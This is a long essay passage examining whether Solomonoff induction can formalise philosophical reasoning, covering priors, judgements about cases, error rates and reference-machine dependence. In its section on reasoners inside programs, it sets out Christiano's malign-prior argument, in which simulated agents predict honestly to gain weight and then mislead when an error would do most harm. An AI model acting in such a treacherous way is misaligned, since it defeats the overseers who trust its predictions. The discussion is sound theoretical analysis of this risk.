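Another option is to keep Solomonoff's form and replace programs with descriptions. In the discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai outlines a prior based on a second-order theory, a formal theory that can talk about all properties of its objects as well as about the objects themselves. Each string that describes an object X adds n^(−l) to the probability of X, where n is the number of symbols in the alphabet and l is the length of the string. (There are n^l strings of length l, so the total stays below 1 only with some extra rule, such as the one that no description may be the beginning of another.)

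Such a language can describe sequences that no program could print, so a reasoner could take seriously the idea that the world contains something uncomputable. The drawback is that the prior can have a definite value that nobody knows how to find, even in principle by running a program for ever. An example from the same discussion is the string "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. According to Dai, the string adds to the probability of 0 if the hypothesis is true and to the probability of 1 if it is false.

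Dai compares this to everyday uncertainty about unproved mathematics. People have to decide whether to look for a fast algorithm without knowing whether one exists, and a principled way of making that decision might also work for the continuum hypothesis. This seems a reasonable hope, but it makes the prior depend on another theory, which would have to be developed first. Sufficiently strong languages also can't define truth for their own sentences, which limits even this larger class.

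A more expressive language doesn't settle the dispute about numbers either. In set theory, "there is a number" is a theorem, and nominalists don't dispute its proof. They disagree with platonists about what accepting the theorem commits us to, and that disagreement is hard to express in a language that already presupposes the objects it describes.

### Whole methods of reasoning

The hypotheses could be models of philosophers rather than philosophical doctrines, so that nobody has to turn a doctrine such as platonism into a prediction. Each hypothesis would be a complete procedure that takes a question and everything people have said about it so far, and returns a probability for each answer. Some would argue like Kant and some like Hume. The mixture would weight their answers by past success, as in prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory in which a forecaster uses the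 advice of a panel of experts and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them.

Treating each hypothesis as a whole method of answering philosophical questions fits the formalism and its optimality guarantee best, since both already concern whole methods of prediction. But the answers have to be scored, and a method that does well on the questions someone can check may be hopeless on the rest. If two methods agree on every question with a known answer, no amount of evidence will change the odds between them. A sceptic who would rather suspend judgement than name a probability also can't enter the class of hypotheses without giving up that position.

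A mixture of methods might predict well without explaining anything. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* described a more satisfying outcome, in which a community solves many philosophical problems to a high technical standard, notices a few "generators" behind the solutions, and finds philosophical reasons to expect the generators to work on new problems. One generator might be translating a problem into one of several standard forms and then solving the standard form. The commenter would count these generators as a solution to metaphilosophy, but expected that people would have to solve a good number of ordinary problems first. Dai gave more weight to the possibility of skipping that stage. He pointed out that somebody who barely understands a particular decision problem can still write a program that uses a good decision theory and leave the problem to the program.

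### Decompositions into concepts

Much of philosophy consists of finding the right concepts, and none of the previous proposals treats that work separately. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, defines philosophical reasoning as deriving an ontology, a way of dividing a domain into higher-level concepts. For example, chemistry uses atoms, molecules and reactions, and economics uses agents, resources and trades. A good ontology is compact, allows accurate predictions, and covers all or nearly all of the domain.

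He borrows a formal version from the AI researcher John Wentworth. Call the low-level details L₁, L₂ and so on, and the high-level concepts H. Then H is a good summary if the details are approximately independent of one another once H is known:

P(L | H) = Πᵢ P(Lᵢ | H)

Ruthenis uses the fragments of a spinning gear as an example, and invented numbers can illustrate the formula. Suppose a gear is equally likely to be steel or brass, and any fragment passes a hardness test with probability 0.9 if it is steel and 0.1 if it is brass. Two fragments both pass with probability 0.41, whereas independence would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so each fragment carries information about the other. Once we know that the gear is steel, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the fragments are independent and the concept "steel" accounts for everything they had in common.

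On this account, most intelligent work uses an H that people already have. An engineer who turns a reactor's specification into instructions for manufacturers is reasoning from H down to L. Philosophy is the search for H. Ruthenis thinks this involves, with help from heuristics that nobody has identified, trying decompositions half at random and keeping the ones that survive. A bad ontology fails on new examples. Phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released, had to have positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals, which gain weight when they burn.

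Ruthenis admits that how to choose L is an open question. He also treats continuing disagreement about H as a sign that no proposed H is correct. That is plausible for psychology, his example, but in philosophy it would count against nearly every position anyone holds. People may also disagree because the right concepts are hard to recognise.

More fundamentally, a decomposition isn't a hypothesis until it includes a probability for each value of H. The probability of the details is then the sum of P(H) × P(L | H) over the values of H. But if that hypothesis is computable, Solomonoff's mixture already contains it and uses only its predictions, so two sets of concepts that predict the same details are again indistinguishable. To reward good concepts, a theory would have to put weights on the decompositions themselves, with some criterion besides prediction for preferring one to another. Ruthenis's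 requirement of compactness might be such a criterion.

### Does anyone have to think of new ideas?

In 1915, Albert Einstein used general relativity to explain a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had noticed more than fifty years earlier. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't supply a prior for a theory introduced this late. The anomaly also can't raise the theory's probability in the usual way, because everyone is already certain that the anomaly exists.

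Solomonoff induction avoids the problems of old evidence and new theories because its list of hypotheses is complete. A program that predicts Mercury's orbit as Einstein's theory does would have been gaining weight since the first observations, whether or not any physicist had thought of the theory. For this reason, Rathmanner and Hutter count both problems among those that universal induction deals with.

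The same idea gives a rule to people with shorter lists of hypotheses. In the toy mixture, only the fair coin was left after the data 110110110. If somebody now thinks of "repeat 110 for ever", whose program is 6 bits long, it should enter with the prior weight it would have had from the start, 1/64, multiplied by its likelihood, which is 1. The coin's weight is 1/8 × 1/512 = 1/4096, so the odds are immediately 64 to 1 in favour of the new hypothesis.

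Philosophers work very differently from Solomonoff induction, at least in the three-part model from Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, where they propose ideas, evaluate them and update a hidden state of mind. Dai thought it might not be too hard to train a machine-learning system to approximate evaluation, and then to search for the ideas it rates highest. But he saw no way to be confident that leaving out the other two parts wouldn't end in disaster. He also thought those parts would be very hard to learn, because there are few examples of people proposing new philosophical ideas to train on, and nobody can observe the hidden state.

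One could argue that proposing ideas and keeping a hidden state only make up for limited computing power. A computer too slow to sum over all programs could draw programs at random in proportion to their weights and score only those. The draws would be its proposals, and the prior would be the distribution they came from. The hidden state could be a compressed record of the updated weights, which ought to affect the next draws. The feeling of confusion also fits this account. One commenter compared it to the state of a Bayesian who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times and then sees tails, whose concentrated beliefs suddenly spread out, so it makes sense to start exploring again.

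This works for proposing ideas, but only if the evaluation is already right. Solomonoff induction can safely consider every hypothesis because it calculates likelihoods, which don't depend on how persuasive a hypothesis is. But human judgement can be fooled, and if a careful reader wrongly accepts one bad argument in a million, an exhaustive search through 10^30 bad arguments will find 10^24 that the reader accepts. With unlimited computing power, the search would probably find the most persuasive argument rather than the best one. People may be protected from this problem because they encounter so few arguments.

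The hidden state is harder to dismiss, because people seem to use it to correct their evaluation. Philosophers who have read Gettier look for lucky truths in other definitions, and some have come to trust verdicts about strange cases less. Solomonoff's mixture can imitate this, since a learner that changes its standards is also a program. But the mixture always judges learners by the same score, log loss on the data. Where such a fixed score exists, a changing hidden state looks like a shortcut. Philosophy has no agreed score, so the hidden state may be an extra mechanism that a formal theory of philosophical reasoning would have to describe.

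### Reasoners inside the programs

The mixture includes every program, so it includes some short ones that simulate whole universes, and some of those universes could contain thinking beings with aims of their own. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016) that such beings might come to control the mixture's predictions. Xu (2020) filled in the argument and added examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

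A simple set of physical laws takes few bits to write down, and Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four states could produce a universe hospitable to life. In the argument, some civilisation there discovers how simple its physics is and realises that what happens in its universe affects the universal prior. It works out where people elsewhere might use that prior to make important decisions, then arranges for its own program to output the data those people are seeing. The program gains weight with each correct symbol, and keeps predicting correctly until a false prediction would serve the civilisation's purposes.

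An honest program that predicts the images from one camera has to be long, because it must specify a universe and then pick out that camera, on one planet among a vast number. The civilisation's program can leave out the camera's location, because its inhabitants choose which data to imitate. Christiano thinks it plausible that their share of the prior exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, which amounts to 20 or 30 bits. The regret bound still holds, but it limits only the total loss, not when the loss occurs. Giving the true symbol a probability of one in a million, once, adds 20 bits of loss, and the bound may allow that when an error would do the most harm.

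Critics reply that the inhabitants couldn't carry out the plan. In the usual set-up, a Turing machine writes to its output tape but never reads it, so nothing inside the simulated universe shows which events end up as output, and the inhabitants would have to guess, however clever they are. Christiano answers that they can influence many possible channels at once and ignore those beyond their control. For example, a rule that reads off the most energetic events in a universe may well be shorter than one that finds an ordinary camera.

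Others point out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside a program could calculate it. But the inhabitants might need only a rough understanding of it, and part of the dispute is how rough that understanding could be. It is also unclear whether the argument applies to the approximations of the prior that people could build.

The debate is still open. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of posts on the subject, includes a post that, judging by its title, accepts that the prior is malign but considers this no big deal. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to give the argument some credence because Solomonoff induction doesn't take into account that anything making predictions about our universe is itself part of it. He still has many reservations about whether the attack would work. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior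 is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it.

If the worry is sound, it applies most directly to a theory of philosophy whose hypotheses are whole methods of reasoning. Each new image from a camera tests the hypotheses that predict it, but most philosophical answers are never tested this way, so an honest method and one that behaves honestly only until an important question comes up could keep the same weight indefinitely. Restricting the class to definitions of some fixed form would keep the simulated reasoners out, but the class would then no longer be guaranteed to contain the theories nobody has thought of.

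## What could take the place of observations

Solomonoff induction learns only through likelihoods, so evidence can separate two hypotheses only if they give some possible observation different probabilities. The proof is short. Suppose two hypotheses have starting weights w(1) and w(2), and μ₁(x) = μ₂(x) for every finite sequence x. After any data x, the odds between them are

w(1) μ₁(x) / w(2) μ₂(x) = w(1) / w(2)

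If two hypotheses give every sequence x the same probability, the likelihoods cancel and the odds between the hypotheses stay at the prior odds. If neither hypothesis ever gives a sequence more than twice the probability that the other gives it, no amount of data can move the odds by more than a factor of two.

Platonism and nominalism about numbers end up in this position if the nominalist can pick a suitable bridge to people's answers. Picking it after seeing the answers might seem like cheating, so suppose both sides commit in advance. The platonist is certain that people judge such matters correctly 80% of the time. The nominalist gives that bridge a probability of one half, and gives the other half to the idea that talk of numbers is so useful that 80% of people take it literally. If eight people out of ten then say that numbers would exist without minds, the answers favour platonism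 by a factor of just under 2. The factor is still just under 2 if we ask a million people and 80% say yes. This is dominance again, because the weight of one half that the nominalist chose in advance ensures that the nominalist's mixture always gives the answers at least half the probability that the platonist gives them.

Philosophical disputes are often about ties like this, so it would help to know whether anything else could serve the purpose that observations serve in Solomonoff's method.

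### Experience and symbols

Dai asks in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* how the method is supposed to work for us even with ordinary observations, since it is defined over strings of symbols while our perceptions consist of "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as what red looks like.

For prediction, we can reasonably encode what someone sees and hears as symbols, as Yudkowsky's dialogue does. The choice of code matters little. If a program can translate between two codes, switching from one to the other changes the bound on total loss by at most about the length of that program.

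But a code preserves only the distinctions that we build into it. Imagine two people with the same history, one of whom has the experience of green wherever the other has the experience of red. They use the same words and stop at the same traffic lights, so their records are identical, and the equal-likelihood proof applies to any two hypotheses that differ only over which person is which. Nor can the existence of experience count as evidence. Every computable measure gives probability 1 to there being some first symbol, whether or not anyone feels anything when it arrives. (Levin's semi-measures can give it less, but only because they allow for a record that never starts.)

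René Descartes took the fact that he was thinking as the one thing he couldn't doubt. In the discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a commenter uses his argument as an example of philosophy and suggests that it relies on a kind of inner perception as well as on reasoning. The commenter argues that the formal and natural sciences exclude consciousness by construction, and that nobody will formalize philosophy until there is progress on consciousness. That seems too strong for philosophy as a whole, since defining knowledge doesn't seem to require such progress. But for questions about experience itself, the encoding already leaves out what is in dispute.

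### Judgements about cases

Philosophical data are usually taken to be judgements about particular cases, for example that the woman who glances at the stopped clock doesn't know the time. In the discussion of *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu treats philosophy as a special case of science that relies on such data, which he calls extremely sparse and noisy. The hypotheses are definitions that try to capture our intuitions, and the intuitions in his examples include general principles as well as judgements about cases. *Logical Induction* lists properties that a good treatment of mathematical uncertainty should have, and its criterion satisfies most of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the maximization of expected utility from conditions on rational preference. Utilitarianism and deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, each fit a good part of our moral intuitions, though Zhu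 thinks both leave much to be desired. In his view, philosophy progresses as science does, when a simpler theory fits the data much better.

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern example, however, the fit is a theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the conditions, which means disputing the data. That is why Dai's question about the source of our intuitions matters. He points out that people's intuitions differ, and that having good ones seems to be an important part of being good at philosophy, but rationality doesn't obviously supply them. A Solomonoff reasoner neither has nor needs this skill, because it is given its symbols. If part of philosophers' work is producing good data, the mixture describes only the rest of their work.

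Zhu and Dai also explain philosophical disagreement differently. Zhu admits that philosophers agree much less than scientists about what the data are, and attributes this mostly to confusion. Dai attributes the disagreement to philosophy being circular. In his view, there are no foundations that everyone accepts, so people can challenge any theory by challenging its assumptions, and other disciplines tend to hand philosophy the foundational questions they can't settle.

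Beckstead (2013) develops the data-fitting picture more fully in a doctoral thesis on the importance of shaping the far future. He treats moral philosophy as Bayesian curve fitting, literally and not as an analogy, and credits the idea to the economist Robin Hanson. A scientist with scattered measurements can always find a wiggly curve that passes through every point, but a straight line that misses a few will usually predict better, because some of the measurements are wrong. The scientist therefore needs hypotheses about the source of the errors as well as about the true curve. In ethics, the measurements are intuitions, the curves are moral theories, and the errors come from bias and other bad influences on judgement.

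His main lesson is that the more error we expect, the more we should rely on our priors. If God supplied the measurements, we could reject any curve that missed a single point. If the measuring device printed "6" whatever we pointed it at, we would have only our priors to rely on.

### The missing error rate

Suppose theory A agrees with 18 out of 20 judgements about cases. Theory B agrees with all 20, but its program is 10 bits longer (a difference that depends on the language in which we write the programs). The universal prior then favours A by 2^10, or 1024 to 1. If each judgement has the same probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, the likelihoods are

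A: (1 − e)^18 × e^2

B: (1 − e)^20

and the judgements favour B by a factor of [(1 − e)/e]^2. The result depends on e:

| Error rate | Factor in favour of B | Cost to A of its two misses | Overall odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 4 bits | A leads by 64 to 1 |
| 10% | 81 | 6.3 bits | A leads by about 13 to 1 |
| 1 in 33 | 1024 | 10 bits | Even |
| 1% | 9801 | 13.3 bits | B leads by about 10 to 1 |
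| 0.1% | 998,001 | 19.9 bits | B leads by about 975 to 1 |

The twenty judgements alone can't settle the error rate, because the estimate depends on which theory is true. If A is true, two of them were wrong, which suggests a rate of about 10%, and at that rate A wins. If B is true, none of them was wrong, which suggests a very low rate, and then B wins. A Bayesian can avoid choosing a single rate by averaging over all of them, but the result then depends on how belief is spread across the rates. An even spread from 0 to 100% leaves A ahead by about 5 to 1, while a spread with nearly all its weight below 1% leaves B ahead.

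More judgements would help if their errors were independent. Suppose B's extra 10 bits describe an exception to A. Each judgement that agrees with B about a new case under the exception multiplies B's odds against A by (1 − e)/e, where e is the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, two more such judgements would turn A's lead of 13 to 1 into a lead of about 6 to 1 for B.

But the new cases may share whatever error affected the old ones. Beckstead compares two compasses. One wavers at random around north, so anybody who watches it long enough can find north. The other wavers around a single reading taken from the first. The second compass is better than nothing, but taking more readings from it won't correct the error in that original reading.

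Gettier cases show that people's judgements can fail to decide between theories of knowledge. We could hold that knowledge is justified true belief and that people misjudge cases where a justified belief is true by luck. Or we could hold that knowledge also requires the absence of such luck and that people judge these cases correctly. Both views give the same probability to every verdict anyone will ever give, so no verdict can change the odds between them. Simplicity doesn't obviously help either, since the exception for luck adds roughly as much length to a theory of error as to a theory of knowledge. We can calibrate a thermometer in melting ice because we already know the ice's temperature, but to calibrate our judgements about knowledge, we would need cases whose right answer we had learned in some other way.

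Experiments can still give a lower bound on the error rate. Beckstead cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers' moral verdicts depended on the order of the cases. If changing the order would change the verdict of one person in five, then at least one verdict in ten across the two orders is wrong, because opposite verdicts on the same case can't both be right. Experiments of this kind can't give an upper bound, because they don't detect errors that everyone makes every time.

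Weinberg's *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* collects similar results for Gettier cases. In one experiment, people read a Gettier case in which a detective thought a suspect was guilty, and nearly half later misremembered the text as saying that he knew. In another, people found a Gettier case less compelling if they had just read about a justified belief that was false. Weinberg grants that most people in nearly all these studies still deny that the characters have knowledge, and that an early finding of cultural differences, which he had published with two colleagues, failed to replicate. He concludes that justified true belief may still be the right definition of knowledge, because "more noise means simpler curves", but he doesn't endorse it, since philosophers have no agreed way to weigh simplicity against fit. Statisticians do have some, which penalize a model for each extra parameter.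 The universal prior also penalizes complexity, in bits, but as the table shows, we can't use it until we know how many bits the penalty for a missed judgement should be.

*Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson, 2023) criticizes philosophers for behaving as if their judgments about cases were almost never wrong. They treat a theory as refuted once they find one case that people judge differently. Williamson calls this method "error-fragile", a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Weinberg, because a single mistaken verdict can lead philosophers to reject a true theory permanently. Taking more care won't help if the mistake comes from a mental shortcut that all humans share. He thinks such a shortcut misleads us about heaps, for example, when we judge at every step that removing one grain leaves a heap a heap.

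Williamson's remedy is to limit how flexible a theory may be, as scientists do. With n data points, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them, errors included, and it will usually miss the next point badly. With a less flexible curve, the wrong points stand out as anomalies. Williamson admits that counting adjustable parameters is only a rough measure of flexibility. A sine wave has three and a cubic equation has four, yet a fast enough wave can be made to pass close to almost any set of points. Program length is a better measure here, because specifying the frequency precisely enough to fit all the points takes many bits.

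Some judgements deserve a very low error rate. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. Derek Parfit imagined one hell in which some people suffer greatly, and a second in which the same people suffer just as much and many others suffer slightly less. Average well-being is higher in the second, so the theory implies that the second hell is better. Beckstead thinks this is usually enough reason to reject the theory, because its supporters had been thinking about people with good lives, and hardly anyone doubts that extra lives of suffering make things worse. But he thinks a few unusual counterexamples aren't enough to reject a theory that otherwise does well, and that ten variations on one strange case count for little more than the case itself.

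An error rate may also make no sense for some concepts. In an essay on AI alignment, Carlsmith compares our intuitions about familiar cases to training data, and describes much of philosophy as extending a concept from these cases to unfamiliar ones. He doubts that there is always a single correct extension. For example, it isn't clear that our existing moral practices have one correct extension to the use of pigs in medical experiments, though we may still care that any extension follows our own way of reflecting. If he is right, somebody has to decide whose considered judgements set the standard before anyone can count errors. We can then fit a curve, but it will describe what those people would endorse.

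### The written record

Philosophers' books and papers could also take the place of observations, since they are already a long sequence of symbols and need no encoding. If we gave the mixture all of them in order of publication, the regret bound would apply in full. On a record that long, the mixture would predict the next paper about as well as any computable method with a program of reasonable length.

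A Solomonoff inductor given philosophical articles as observations would predict what philosophers write rather than which of their views are true. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 that the next article about numbers will defend platonism. If philosophers would write the same things whether or not numbers exist, that probability would be the same in both cases.

Log loss can even push the mixture away from the truth. Suppose nine out of ten ancient authors who mention slavery accept it. One forecaster gives acceptance a probability of 0.9 each time. Another gives condemnation 0.9, perhaps because slavery is wrong and this forecaster predicts that philosophers will notice. After ten authors, the odds have shifted by a factor of 9^8, about 43 million, towards the forecaster that favoured acceptance. The numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Beckstead points out that Aristotle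 endorsed slavery and that Kant offered contorted justifications for atrocious opinions about women and about rebellion against unjust states. Adding "the correct answer is" to the end of the record doesn't help, because the mixture would only forecast how a text containing those words continues.

A more promising idea is that the mixture might be able to predict what philosophers would write after another thousand years of argument, since they criticize one another and did eventually stop defending slavery. If argument tends towards the truth, that forecast would be excellent evidence. But the record can't confirm that argument tends towards the truth, because philosophers who were converging on a shared mistake could leave the same kind of record. Weinberg describes a smaller version of the problem. Epistemologists have spent half a century developing theories that respect Gettier's verdict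 and have done little to explore the alternatives, so their near-consensus partly reflects what they chose to study. A tally of that literature would therefore count one verdict many times.

The record is still valuable to someone who can judge its contents. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* suggests that humans could make philosophical progress by snooping on the internet of a nearby alien civilisation and taking its arguments. Another commenter replies that somebody else would have done the thinking. The mixture is like a snooper who can guess the next line of every alien text. Its best programs might contain detailed simulations of good philosophers, but the formalism cannot identify which of them are right.

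### Arguments as they arrive

Philosophers mostly change their minds because of arguments and objections. A Solomonoff reasoner with unlimited computing power learns nothing from an argument as such, because its updated weights depend only on the data x, and an argument only derives a consequence of what the reasoner already has. When the reasoner calculates ξ(x), it already takes into account every consequence that matters for its predictions.

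Hearing an argument adds symbols to the reasoner's data, and the reasoner can learn about the speaker from them, as it might from a cough. It would have learned about Gettier and his readers from Gettier's paper, but it could already have worked out what the justified true belief account of knowledge implies about someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock.

An argument often shows people that their beliefs conflict. Suppose someone gives a moral theory a probability of 0.7 and some claim X a probability of 0.4, and then learns that the theory implies X. A theory can't be more probable than something it implies, so at least one number has to change. The person could lower the theory's probability to 0.4, raise X's to 0.7, or move both to a figure in between. The laws of probability allow all of these. This is a small example of the circularity Dai describes, in which defenders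 of the theory accept X and critics reject the theory. Solomonoff induction has no rule for repairing such a conflict, because its reasoner's probabilities are always consistent.

Beckstead shows how limited reasoners can treat their own checking as observation. In his example, someone can't prove the theorem that every differentiable function is continuous (roughly, that a function with a definite slope at every point has no jumps), but can test functions for continuity, with a 20% chance of error each time. If 80 out of 100 tests on one function come out positive, and the errors are independent, the odds in favour of continuity rise by a factor of 4^60, or about 10^36. If the method always fails on certain kinds of function, later tests add no evidence beyond the first. Beckstead uses the example to show that the Bayesian approach also suits subjects that people pursue by pure thought,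 but he doesn't claim to solve known problems with Bayesian reasoning about mathematics.

Arguments can be treated the same way. Suppose that after a thorough search, philosophers find a convincing argument for 90% of true theses and for 60% of false ones. Finding a convincing argument then multiplies the odds on a thesis by only 1.5, while failing to find one divides them by 4. If philosophers have found a convincing argument on each side, as they arguably have about numbers, the two factors cancel, leaving the odds unchanged.

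These rates are invented, and real ones would have to come from theses whose truth we can check independently. Mathematicians have many such theses, because people eventually prove or refute a good number of conjectures, but philosophers have few. The strength of a philosophical argument is therefore hard to estimate, for the same reason as the strength of a judgement about a case.

### Results from mathematics and science

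Findings from other subjects are the closest thing to ordinary observations, because they don't depend on philosophers' verdicts. Chen (2022), in *Philosophy as a Cognitive Enterprise*, follows Williamson and W. V. Quine in treating philosophy as continuous with science. On this view, philosophers can work mostly from the armchair, by deduction and inference to the best explanation, but they must also use the results of the natural sciences.

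Sometimes such a result is direct evidence against a philosophical claim. Kant thought we could know without any measurement that physical space obeys Euclid's geometry, and the success of general relativity is strong evidence that it doesn't. More often the claim survives in a modified form. Presentism is the view that only the present exists, so it seems to need a fact about what is happening now throughout the universe. In special relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and no experiment can settle the disagreement. A presentist can reply that one observer is right but nobody can ever detect which. This version makes exactly the same predictions as special relativity, so the equal-likelihood proof applies. The physics has made presentism more complicated, and whether that should count against it depends on the prior.

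The dispute over whether numbers exist has followed a similar course. Quine argued that we should believe in numbers because our best scientific theories require them. In 1980 Hartry Field replied with a version of Newton's theory of gravity that doesn't refer to numbers. Both versions make the same predictions about every planet, so astronomical observations can't settle which to accept. Philosophers now argue about which version is simpler and whether Field's method extends to the rest of physics.

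Williamson holds that anything we know is part of our evidence, in philosophy as elsewhere, so he rejects the search for a special substitute for observation. Philosophers can use thought experiments and also real examples, such as the people who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but can't explain how. He distinguishes evidence, which must be true because nobody can know something false, from data, which can be false. A verdict on a thought experiment is a piece of data, like a reading from an instrument. According to *Biting Bullets*, a review of his book on overfitting, he has also argued that doubts aimed specifically at philosophical intuition turn into doubts about all knowledge.

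That argument has some force here, because no observation establishes the overall error rate of our senses either. The difference between perception and philosophy seems to be one of degree. We can check sight against touch, and people with faulty eyesight walk into doors. One commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* writes that in philosophy "reality doesn't push back" when a hypothetical case is difficult to test.

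Williamson's account also changes how evidence affects the odds. If we know that the woman with the stopped clock doesn't know the time, then the theory that knowledge is justified true belief has a likelihood of zero. If we only seem to know it, our verdict isn't evidence, though the fact that we gave it may be. So instead of asking how often such verdicts are wrong, we have to ask whether we know this one to be true. Similarly, most people would say they know that there are prime numbers greater than 100. Taken literally, this implies that there are numbers, so nominalism would contradict the evidence. A nominalist will reply that we know only something weaker, perhaps that there are such primes according to arithmetic.

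So the two sides can disagree about what the evidence is even when it is ordinary. Another commenter in the same discussion suggests a reason this happens so often in philosophy. Physicists and mathematicians take for granted that their symbols refer to what they are supposed to, the commenter says, while philosophers also have to study how people form categories. Two Solomonoff reasoners may start with different priors, but they read the same tape and never have to argue about what is written on it.

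## The prior and the choice of reference machine

If one theory's program is 10 bits longer than another's, Solomonoff induction assigns it a prior probability 1024 times lower. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and anyone can invent a language. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai finds it confusing that a formal version of Ockham's razor leaves its user to pick a universal machine, and he asks whether this shows that complexity is subjective.

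### The invariance theorem

Defenders of the method usually answer with a theorem, which Solomonoff proved in his original two-part paper, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Let U and V be two universal machines, and write K_U(h) and K_V(h) for the lengths of the shortest programs for a hypothesis h on each. There is a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on h, such that

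|K_U(h) − K_V(h)| ≤ c, for every hypothesis h

To prove it, start from the fact that U is universal. Some string t therefore makes U imitate V, so that U does with the program tq whatever V does with q. In other words, t is a translator. Now let q be the shortest program for h on V. Then tq is a program for h on U, and the shortest one can't be longer:

K_U(h) ≤ K_V(h) + length of t

Swapping the machines gives the same inequality with a translator in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. Neither translator depends on h, so the same c works for every hypothesis.

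Since each bit halves a weight, the weights that the two machines give to any hypothesis differ by at most a factor of 2^c. Summing over all hypotheses gives the same result for the mixtures:

ξ_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) ξ_V(x), for every sequence x

The total loss of either mixture therefore exceeds that of the other by at most c bits. Simple universal machines can generally simulate one another with a few hundred bits of input, so c might be 300. Over a million symbols, the choice of machine would then change the average loss by at most 0.0003 bits per symbol.

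A long run of data also settles which of two hypotheses is better. With c at 300, the two machines can disagree about the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of up to 2^600, or 600 bits. Suppose the hypotheses predict opposite results for a series of measurements, each with an independent 10% chance of error. Each measurement then moves the odds towards the true hypothesis by about 2.5 bits on average, so a thousand move them by about 2500 bits, which is enough for scientists who start with different machines to reach the same conclusion.

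Someone who gives probability 1/2 to every answer loses only 20 bits in total over twenty yes-or-no judgements, so a bound of 300 bits does not guarantee better predictions than guessing. For any number m, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also construct a universal machine that has no program of m bits or fewer. With that machine, the bound on wrong predictions does not limit how many of the first m predictions are wrong.

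Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether we fix the machines or the data first. Any two fixed machines give converging values for a sequence's complexity *per symbol* as the sequence grows, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines whose measures differ by any amount. Philosophers are in the second position because they have a limited stock of judgements and don't agree on a machine.

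### Two machines, one body of evidence

Suppose again that theory A agrees with 18 of 20 judgements and theory B with all 20, and that each judgement has a 10% chance of being wrong. The judgements then favour B by a factor of 81.

To make this concrete, let A be the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and let B add that the belief must not be true by luck. Machine 1 has basic operations for recognising justification, truth and belief, so B needs extra code to exclude luck. Machine 2 has a basic operation for recognising knowledge. On machine 2, B is just that operation, and A becomes the awkward "knowledge, or else a justified belief that is true by luck". If we leave out the code that all these programs share, the lengths might be:

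| Machine | Program for A | Program for B | Odds before the judgements | Odds after the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 (justification is basic) | 20 bits | 30 bits | A leads by 1024 to 1 | A leads by about 13 to 1 |
| Machine 2 (knowledge is basic) | 30 bits | 20 bits | B leads by 1024 to 1 | B leads by about 83,000 to 1 |

The two reasoners' final odds differ by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, although they have the same evidence and the same error rate. The invariance theorem allows this gap even if each translator is only 10 bits long, little more than one typed character.

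Nelson Goodman described the same trick in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and has been observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and has not been observed before then. We think of "grue" as a complicated word built out of "green" and "blue", but for people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would be the complicated word. Machine 2 isn't an eccentric choice, since Williamson has long argued that epistemologists should take knowledge as basic instead of defining it in terms of belief.

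More judgements could bring the two machines into agreement, but only if the judgements' errors were independent. Nine more independent judgements on cases where the theories disagree, eight of them for A, would put A ahead by about 58 to 1 even on machine 2. If all nine supported A but rested on a single intuition, they would count as one judgement, and B would still lead on machine 2 by more than 9000 to 1.

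For theories that make the same predictions, such as the rival views about numbers, the gap never closes, although different universal priors do converge in their predictions, with probability 1, as the data grow. (Computable approximations are worse off, according to Sterkenburg, since two of them may never agree even about predictions.)

### When the reasoner chooses its evidence

Solomonoff induction does not choose its data, whereas philosophers partly choose their evidence by deciding which authors to read and which cases to think up. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, also influences what it observes, and Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for it.

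Their "dogmatic prior" can be built around any computable rule of conduct, however silly. The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to a world that looks ordinary while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it, and it multiplies all the ordinary weights by 1/200. Every computable world still has a positive weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior. As long as the agent obeys, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing world. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects less than 0.01 from breaking the rule. It keeps obeying, without ever finding out that the punishment is imaginary, as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obedience.

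A philosopher who is sure that some line of argument is worthless, and so never reads it, is in much the same state. Leike and Hutter mention remedies, such as making the agent explore more than it calculates is best. Universities arguably do something similar when they employ people to defend unlikely views.

### Putting background knowledge into the machine

For years Solomonoff regarded the dependence on a machine as a flaw and looked for an objective machine. He later decided he didn't need one, because people put what they already know into the prior by choosing the machine. An astronomer, for example, can legitimately use a language with calculus built in. Defenders also suggest keeping the machine fixed and placing the background knowledge before the data. If that knowledge includes most of science, the combined data are long enough that the choice of machine should matter less.

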